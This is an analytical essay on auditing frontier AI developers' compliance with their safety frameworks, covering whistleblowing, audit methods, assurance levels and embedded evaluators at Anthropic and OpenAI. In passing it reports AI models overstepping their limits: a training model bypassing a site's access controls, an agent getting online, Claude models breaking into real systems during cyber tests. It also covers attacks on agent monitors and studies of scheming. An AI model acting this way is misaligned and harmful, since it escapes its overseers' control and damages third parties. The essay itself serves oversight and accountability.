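Employees can tell an auditor what the official records leave out. For example, an auditor who read only OpenAI's security alerts from this summer would have started with the network probing on 27 June, but the team that saw the message board could have told the auditor about it a month earlier.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to act, about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors every quarter.

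The definition of a protected employee is narrow. An engineer who maintains a package store and notices strange messages in it may not count as responsible for safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported something she reasonably believed was illegal, but much of what went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic may not have been illegal.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee can raise a concern about a possible violation, and the company promises to investigate. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy let staff report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the complaint was about the officer. Being able to go to the board is essential when the officer also helps decide on releases.

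OpenAI also lets any employee propose an incident for public disclosure. In one published case, a model in training got around the access controls of a government statistics site. If staff disagree about whether to publish, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This creates a potential conflict of interest, since an incident may reveal a weakness in safeguards the group approved. The board committee, or an internal auditor if OpenAI had one for its framework, would be a better judge.

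Former employees can be good witnesses too, if they are free to talk. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff could lose their vested shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox reported on them. An auditor should ask for the current agreements before deciding how much weight to give former employees' silence.

She should also read the log of internal reports and check how the company closed each one. An empty log for this summer would be a bad sign at either OpenAI or Anthropic, because both had plenty to report.

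## How an outside compliance audit works

An outside auditor starts with the records of a company's own checks and uses them to find out whether the company followed its safety framework. No agreed procedure exists for this yet. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that without agreed procedures for auditing AI security, regulators can't evaluate compliance and companies can't demonstrate it.

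Two proposals fill much of the gap. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) works through the practical choices in checking a company against its own framework. Several of the team work at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader audit that also tests models, and grades how far readers should trust the audit's conclusions. Both papers borrow heavily from financial auditing. Homewood and colleagues say "review" because "audit" usually implies a legal duty and a higher level of assurance, but the work is much the same.

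### Agreeing what to check

The company and the auditor first sign a contract that states which models, dates and parts of the framework the audit covers. A narrow scope can make a safety audit as misleading as a narrow security certificate, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope if they find something unexpected. They also suggest that auditors write down what would count as a failure before seeing any results, as scientists do when they register a study in advance.

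The auditor then needs criteria she can apply. A promise to "keep the safety case up to date" doesn't tell her what to look for. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this:

- **Grade each promise as written.** This is cheap, and readers can compare the grades with the published framework. But two auditors may read a vague promise differently.
- **Turn each promise into controls.** A control is a specific policy, process or technical measure that lowers risk. For the safety case, the controls might include two named employees who monitor it, a review of threats every quarter and a meeting after each release. The auditor tests a random selection of them.
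- **Grade how mature each process is.** The paper's example has five levels, from improvised to fully optimised, and companies often aim for the third. This takes a lot of work and probably goes beyond a compliance check.

Controls are the best of these for most clauses because an auditor can observe them. But under the paper's proposal, the company or a firm it hires writes the controls out of public view, so a strong public promise could become weak controls, and the company would still pass. The auditor should check whether the controls are enough to fulfill the promise and say so in her report if they aren't.

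### Getting access

Companies worry about revealing trade secrets to auditors, who worry about being shown only what looks good. The usual compromise is to give auditors extensive access under tight security. The auditor might work at the company's offices or on a monitored laptop, read the most sensitive files in a supervised room, and take no copies.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) go further in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They recommend giving embedded evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. The company could still refuse a request, but only for a specific reason that it shares with the evaluator. They wrote mainly about the risks of AI agents inside a company, but the rule would suit a compliance audit just as well, because the auditor can report a refusal along with the stated reason.

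Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses a request without a good reason. Similarly, financial auditors who can't get enough evidence must qualify their opinion or decline to give one.

How much access to a model an auditor needs depends on what the audit is testing. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit, using small neural networks as the auditors. They varied each auditor's access to the model's internals, number of queries and computing power. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to the model's inner layers was decisive for catching a developer who had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Some access to the inner layers was also crucial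 for detecting lies by language models, but seeing more of them did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

The first two experiments used small classifiers, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier models. The second result is still a useful warning that an auditor who can only send queries may struggle to tell whether the answers are genuine. Checking the date on an approval, however, requires no access to the model.

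Outside auditors are often limited more by time than by access. Goyal and colleagues point out that the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face breach had six days and seven questions agreed in advance.

### Collecting evidence and testing controls

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four kinds. Applied to a single release, they would tell an auditor different things:

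| Kind of evidence | Examples | What it can show about a release |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements from managers | Who had the authority to approve it |
| Procedural | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails | Which steps the company required, and which left a record |
| Operational | Staff interviews, message threads, watching a process from start to finish | Whether staff followed the steps in practice |
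| Technical | Test results, system logs, the auditor's own tests | Whether the safeguards worked |

The first two kinds are easy to collect and reveal little confidential information, but they mostly describe what should have happened. An auditor who relied on them could easily miss that a team filled in its approval forms after the release.

The auditor has to see a control operate to test whether it works. She can follow one model from its first dangerous-capability test to its release and note who did what at each step. She can rerun some of the company's evaluations to see whether she gets similar results, and check that customers use the same model the staff tested. She can also stage an incident and time the response. Such an exercise at OpenAI might have shown in advance how slowly staff would stop the agent that got online in September.

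Interviews help only if employees speak openly. They may stay quiet because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or own shares that gain value when a model is released. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys and a clear statement from management about what confidentiality agreements allow. They also suggest paying bonuses for compliance, which seems riskier because it would give staff another reason to hide a lapse.

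### From findings to remedies

A list of departures from the framework is of little use unless it separates the serious ones from the trivial. US financial auditors sort weaknesses in a company's controls into three grades: deficiency, significant deficiency and material weakness. A material weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that a major error will get into the accounts.

A safety auditor could grade lapses in much the same way, by the harm each could have allowed. Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 would be a deficiency. The techniques missing from its tests that year would be at least a significant deficiency. Releasing a model above a threshold without the required safeguards would get the most serious grade, even if nobody was harmed.

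The company then sees a draft. It can correct factual errors and supply evidence that the auditor missed, but the auditor decides the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want the record to include the company's objections and how the auditor dealt with them. An arbitrator could settle any remaining disputes.

The final report should state the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasons for them, any recommendations, and what evidence, if any, the company withheld. The board should receive the full report, but the public will usually get less. A company can abuse its right to remove secrets by also removing bad news. Charnock and colleagues would give the company only a narrow right to redact and leave editorial control with the evaluator. They would also have the evaluator say whether the redactions affect the conclusions, which is very useful to readers and hardly burdens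 the company.

Charnock and colleagues also propose a procedure for fixing problems. The company makes one senior employee responsible for the response and publishes a plan that says which recommendations it will adopt. Serious problems that remain unresolved go to the board or a similar body. Later, the evaluator tests whether the fixes still work. A compliance auditor should also test them, because an entry marked "closed" in a company's tracking system doesn't show that the fix works.

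### GovAI's three versions of a review

Homewood and colleagues organise their paper around six questions and offer three answers to each. Companies can mix these answers. The "Big Four" in the table are the accounting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
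| What evidence do they see? | Structural only | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| How do they judge compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a short list of controls | Against a detailed list of controls |
| What does the company disclose? | That a review took place | The overall result in public, and a summary to important customers, industry bodies and government | A summary in public, and detailed results to the same groups |
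| Do failings delay any releases or other work? | No | Yes, until the company complies in a few key areas | Yes, until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
| When do reviews happen? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The paper identifies three benefits of an outside review. It improves compliance, because people tend to work more carefully when they expect an audit, and employees sometimes tell an outsider things they have not told their managers. It also reassures people outside the company, including competitors. Reassuring competitors matters because some frameworks let a company accept more risk if its rivals already do, and a review could show that the rivals are being careful. Finally, directors learn whether staff follow the policy the board approved.

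The paper weighs these benefits against the risk of leaks, the fees and staff time required, and the difficulty of judging vague promises or questioning nervous employees. A review can also reach the wrong conclusion, creating false confidence in a company or harming it without cause. According to the paper, companies can manage these problems with methods that other industries already use, such as appointing one employee to coordinate the review or doing an internal review first to fix obvious lapses.

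They consider both the minimalist and the more ambitious versions feasible for a leading company's first review. The minimalist version hardly seems worth doing, except as practice. Its reviewer would read organisation charts and board minutes, which rarely show whether a biological test took place on time. The company could then announce that a review had happened without giving the result. A company that did only this could probably still claim to have kept its White House promise to hire an outside auditor.

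The more comprehensive version is much better, mainly because the reviewer sees internal reports and approval emails and can ask the staff about them. Its weakness is that the public would learn the overall result but not which clauses the reviewer checked. The Illinois law requires more disclosure, because the public gets a redacted copy of the report itself.

The choices also depend on one another. Hiring an evaluation firm adds little if its experts can read only organisation charts, and a detailed list of controls is useless to a reviewer who can't check whether the developer applied them.

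### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two auditors can report finding no problems after doing very different amounts of work. Financial auditing deals with this by distinguishing reasonable from limited assurance.

An annual audit of a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence. The auditor tests records and controls, then states that in her opinion the accounts are fair in all material respects. A review, which is common for quarterly accounts, gives limited assurance. The accountant mostly asks questions and looks for figures that seem odd. She then reports that nothing came to her attention to suggest that the accounts need material changes.

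The second statement is weaker than it sounds, because an auditor who checks less may find fewer problems. The same difference would apply to a safety framework. "We found no sign that the company released a model without safeguards" would give only limited assurance, while "the company complied with its release rule in all material respects" would give reasonable assurance and need much more evidence. The "substantially complied" test in the Illinois law seems to require reasonable assurance.

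Even reasonable assurance does not rule out mistakes or deliberate fraud, though the public often expects it to. Auditors are better at finding mistakes than at detecting fraud.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues extend this idea to frontier AI with four AI Assurance Levels. The second level roughly corresponds to reasonable assurance, and the top two go beyond it. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

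| Level | Time and cost | Access and evidence | What an auditor could conclude | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
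| 2, moderate | Several months; about $1 million or more | Some access to model internals, samples of logs, decision records, past incidents, interviews across the company | The company followed its release rule for this model, and its test results hold up when repeated | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has done no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools |
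| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, surprise inspections, hardware that gives cryptographic proof of how it was used | The company complied, even allowing for determined attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At level 1 she mostly accepts what the company tells her. At level 2 she relies mainly on evidence she gathered herself, but assumes that her samples are representative and that nobody is deceiving her. At level 3 she looks for deception, and at level 4 she assumes that a well-funded opponent is trying to fool her. Brundage and colleagues have treaties in mind for level 4, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

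The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which could mean, for example, companies that came within three months of the state of the art during the past year. Higher levels cost more, so they make sense where a wrong conclusion would do more damage. Auditors had already done a few level 1 assessments when the paper came out in January. According to the paper, level 2 would be possible by the middle of 2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising their methods. It described level 3 as very difficult at the time and level 4 as infeasible.

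The level 1 baseline is sensible for testing what a model can do, but it is too low for a compliance audit. A compliance audit exists to find gaps between a company's documents and its practice, and the paper acknowledges that a level 1 auditor can't detect them. Its example of a conclusion about a release rule appears only at level 2. The paper also acknowledges that level 1 work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

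Cost is a weak reason to stop at level 1. A $1 million audit would cost even the smallest developer covered by the state laws only about 0.2% of its annual revenue. Finding enough qualified people and persuading companies to open their records will probably be harder than paying for the audit.

### A worked example

Suppose a framework contains the clause "no release above the threshold without the required safeguards". The auditor first determines which kinds of release the clause covers and which version of the framework was in force.

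Next, the auditor needs a complete list of releases. The company's list may be missing a release that skipped the process, so she shouldn't rely on it alone. She can compare it with product announcements, deployment logs and records of which models served customers.

For each release she then looks for:

1. the test results, and the decision on whether the model had crossed the threshold;
2. the safeguards that the framework required at that level;
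3. evidence that each safeguard was running when the release began;
4. an approval from someone with the authority to give it.

The order of the dates matters as much as the documents. For example, an auditor might find that a company approved a model the day before the final test of its misuse filter. The company might reply that an engineer had already messaged the result to the decision-maker. If that message exists and predates the approval, the company failed only to keep proper records. Otherwise, it approved the release without knowing whether a required safeguard worked, which is far more serious.

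How many cases she must check depends on how often they occur. Suppose a control fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and the cases are independent. The chance of finding no failures in *n* checks is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Cases checked, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
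|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A company might make six major releases in a year. Even if the auditor checked all six and found no problems, she could not rule out a process that fails more than a third of the time. Checking only some of them would be worse, because if one of the six lacked a safeguard and she checked three, she would have a 50% chance of missing it.

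She therefore has to examine every release decision. She will then know what happened in all six cases, but the 39% still applies to any prediction about the seventh. To judge how reliable the process is, she would have to look at how people made the decisions, for example whether the reviewers ever said no.

Log entries are different because there are too many to read. If a misuse filter handles two million requests a year, checking 300 at random and finding no failures would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. That would still allow up to about 20,000 failures a year, which might be tolerable for a spam filter but not for one that blocks help with biological weapons.

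The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but software failures often come in bursts. If somebody switched the filter off for one weekend, and requests arrived evenly through the year, a random sample of 300 requests would have about a one in five chance of missing it. A simple program could search the whole log for such gaps. The auditor should sample frequent events that need human judgement, such as how staff handled routine alerts, but read the file on every severe alert.

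Tests by the UK AI Security Institute indicate that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). A monitoring log with no alerts is therefore becoming weaker evidence that nothing went wrong.

### Objections to auditing

**An audit can confirm that a company followed its framework even if the framework is weak.** Homewood and colleagues accept this and leave the framework's adequacy to a separate review. They want companies to replace optional phrases with conditions. For example, where Anthropic wrote that it "may" consult outside experts, it could say when it must. They also suggest that reviewers list the clauses too vague to check.

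Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors judge companies against laws, standards and good practice as well as the companies' own promises. This would catch more weak rules, but only where a precise standard exists, and they acknowledge that no set of criteria is yet both accepted and detailed enough. For now, the list of vague clauses is probably the more useful remedy. If a company that promised little published its audit report, the public could at least read the auditor's statement that it had promised little.

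**Auditors can leak secrets.** Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure covers outside firms of all kinds, so it is weak evidence about auditors in particular. But an auditor's notes on a developer's security weaknesses would be valuable to a thief. Homewood and colleagues propose remedies including background checks, limits on what each reviewer can see and a log of every file they open.

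Charnock and colleagues add that working at the company's offices is safer than sending material out, though an auditor on site may overhear things unrelated to the audit. Technical tools might eventually let auditors test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such tool, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

Compliance auditors rarely need a model's weights or training methods, the secrets that companies most want to protect, because most of their evidence is about dates, approvals and test results. Banks and cloud providers already let outside auditors examine their security, and the auditors often find weaknesses that a thief could have used.

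Audit findings can go out of date because a developer may change a model, its filters or the framework itself several times between annual audits. Brundage and colleagues propose timing checks to match the pace of change. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and use automated monitoring for systems that change from day to day. A certificate would no longer be valid after an important change. It is hard to decide which changes count as important, and Brundage and colleagues say that nobody has agreed on this.

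This objection is weaker against compliance audits than against tests of models. A finding that the company followed its release rule in March is still true in December, even if the company has replaced the model since. Over time, though, the finding gives less reason to expect the company to follow the rule again. Annual audits would be enough to hold a company accountable for its past conduct, but a customer deciding whether to trust this week's model would need more recent evidence.

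An audit can turn into box-ticking, because a company that knows what the auditor will count can improve the count without improving safety. For example, it might hold every required meeting but discuss nothing of substance. Brundage and colleagues take this risk seriously, partly because US inspectors have repeatedly criticised financial auditors for box-ticking. They recommend fixed goals with flexible methods, tests in which experts try to break the safeguards, and an official body that inspects the auditors.

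These measures would help, but financial auditing in the United States has had such a body for more than twenty years and still has the problem. Some box-ticking is probably unavoidable, and some of it is useful. If OpenAI had been required to tick a box before each cyber test confirming that its monitors were running, someone might have noticed this summer that they were not.

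## Who the outside reviewers are and how independent they are

Most of the outside reviewers now working inside frontier AI developers are research groups that study models, not auditors who check records. Anthropic gives six people from METR much the same access as its own staff, while OpenAI has agreed to narrower projects with four organisations. Some reviewers have publicly disagreed with the companies and found weaknesses, but none has published a check of whether a company followed its whole safety framework.

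### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to the text quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), their role would include verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments", which is close to a compliance audit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise about access.

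Anthropic named its first team a month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish. It is in early talks with Hugging Face.

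OpenAI announced its four reviewers, which it calls "embedded assessors", on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that examines what happens inside models.

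| Reviewer | Task | Access | Payment | Publication and company control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Employee-like, for six people | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could subvert their training or controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Unclear | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
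| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of the run's saved models, transcripts and monitoring records | Unclear | Public findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Editorial control; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
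| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Models' internal workings | Unclear | Some public findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will at least publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

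Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that reviewers can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

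A compliance auditor tracing who knew about the Hugging Face warning signs in May would need access to Slack, though it may not matter much for studying how a model reasons.

Apollo Research also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently, according to the rule quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing one employee's misunderstanding as fact. But if an employee reports a backdated approval, the reviewer can't publish that claim until OpenAI confirms it or she finds independent evidence, such as the log entry.

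Despite these limits, both companies' arrangements improve on the usual practice of testing a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the danger arose much earlier in development. This is right, because the main model in the breach was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

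### The other signatories and the December deadline

Google and Meta have let METR review them before, but only in a pilot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. METR says it has also piloted risk assessments with Amazon.

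The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), cites calls for embedded evaluators from Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. But Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have no public terms like Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

By early December, none of the six signatories of the White House accord had publicly named a new auditor for the 31 December deadline. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling its commitments. This fits the September text, which allows an "auditor or evaluator". But the December list of deadlines refers to an outside auditor, which is harder to reconcile with a six-week study of alignment tests. Unless OpenAI also hires someone to check its records, it may meet the deadline without any outside examination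 of compliance.

### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best published record of what an outside reviewer can achieve. They began in October 2025 with a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. For that review, METR read an unredacted copy of the report and a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, sent written questions and interviewed key employees.

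The sharpest disagreement concerned Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued in one section that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and cited a survey of how staff used them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this:

- The survey was small and its questions were too coarse. Its framing was also poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.
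- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer.
- The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic then planned changes to the public report, METR reviewed those too and published both its original and updated reviews so that readers could compare them.

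This review examined a risk argument rather than a model or compliance. Even so, the miscounted answer, a small error that Anthropic's staff had missed, is the kind a compliance auditor would look for.

METR's third criticism soon became more important. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. The unredacted version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

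In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is the closest METR has come to a compliance question, because crossing a threshold can trigger duties under a safety framework. A compliance auditor could then ask who decided that the models had not crossed it, and whether that person had seen the 1.97 figure.

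On the same day, METR published a wider study, which assessed how fast Anthropic was improving its models rather than a single model, a risk argument or compliance. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate as about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

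Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

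METR's earlier reviews had needed few redactions. Its March review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 covers five redacted passages. METR (2026) thought that publishing any of them would have harmed Anthropic in some way while adding little to the public's understanding of the risk. It also corrected the stated reasons for two of the redactions. One passage labelled as intellectual property was another kind of commercially sensitive information, and a passage withheld for public safety also concerned operational security.

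An October review of another section of the August report had no redactions, though Anthropic had the right to veto it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the internal version of the report, under terms agreed before the new access began.

The public therefore saw less of METR's evidence after METR gained more access and a stronger right to publish. This could happen without bad faith by Anthropic, because a reviewer who sees more secrets has more to leave out. But when reviewers have deep access, the public has to trust their judgement, so their independence matters more.

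### What reviewers found in models and safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute reviewed a model, Claude Mythos 5, by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its normal practice for cyber tests, and the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off.

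The institute published this on 4 August, though it was embarrassing for both the institute and Anthropic. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default. Anthropic published its own analysis in October alongside an independent report. The case shows that outside testers need their own safety rules, because a model tester's mistake can damage a stranger's computer, which an accountant's mistake rarely does.

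METR has also examined OpenAI's safeguards. METR's *Updates* records that a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks this autumn attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring misaligned agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, much as METR had at Anthropic in March. These reviews judged whether a safeguard worked, but did not establish whether either company had promised a safeguard that good.

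Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems. This summer, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude broke into real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

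Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth case, but it might not have done so without having to organize its records for METR. Financial auditors often see the same effect, because companies organize their accounts before an audit.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter in September, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Others work for organisations that would gain from more outside evaluation, among them Transluce, METR and SecureBio. They all signed in a personal capacity.

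The letter sets five conditions for credible embedded evaluation:

1. Evaluators are independent. A frontier AI developer does not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment depends on their findings. They control what they write and disclose conflicts of interest.
2. Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
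3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.
4. Companies cannot retaliate against evaluators for unwelcome findings, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's senior staff who do comparable work, including private conversations with employees.

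Neither company fully meets the list:

| Condition | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Mostly met. METR takes no payment but has social ties to AI company staff | Varies. Transluce takes no payment, while Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Several organisations | Partly met. SecureBio and Accenture add expertise but have less access | Partly met. Four organisations, but the first projects all concern alignment and safeguards |
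| Transparency | Partly met. METR can describe what Anthropic redacted, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Partly met. Transluce publishes its terms and can go to a board committee, but cannot report on internal-only models |
| No retaliation | Partly met. METR doesn't depend on Anthropic's money, but Anthropic can end its access | Partly met for Transluce, which takes no payment but needs OpenAI's agreement for a larger study |
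| Employee-level access | Mostly met, for six people | Not met |

OpenAI does better than Anthropic on one part of the third condition, at least on the published terms. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so at least some directors will know what OpenAI redacts from the public report. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee.

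The ban on reporting about internal-only models is a serious weakness. These models have caused the worst incidents this year, and nobody outside can study them, whereas the public has some chance to study released models.

An unpaid reviewer can still have a reason to please the company it reviews. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while negotiating for the access it needs for its second. This gives Transluce the same incentive to be lenient as an accountant who hopes to keep a client, though it may not act on that incentive.

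The letter cites the AEF-1 standard as an example of how to write down such conditions. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its pilot. If every reviewer did the same, readers could compare reviews of different companies much more easily.

### Ties between reviewers and companies

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant would usually have to withdraw from an audit if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing.

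METR does lack the authority of a bank examiner, to whom Amodei compared the evaluators. A bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave. The argument that METR is too close to Anthropic is weaker, because METR has said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that Anthropic may have crossed a threshold without saying so. But METR agreed in both cases that the risk was low. It has not had to tell Anthropic that a model is too dangerous to keep using, which would test their friendly relationship much more.

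Gyges goes too far in writing that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight, because Anthropic could have done that more easily by inviting no outside reviewers.

Working on site could bring reviewers and staff closer still. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, describes auditors who get a badge and a desk and join the Friday drinks, so that criticising the company means criticising friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to the company's people above all, and that a million documents are no more use to them than none.

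Companies could help keep reviewers independent by rotating them every year or two, though each new team would need months to learn how the company works. They could also stop reviewers from moving straight into jobs at companies they have reviewed. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

A reviewer may also have ties to a developer from earlier work together. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the new project builds on joint research in which Apollo stress-tested OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming. That experience makes Apollo a better reviewer, but if OpenAI adopted any of Apollo's suggestions, Apollo may now be partly judging its own work.

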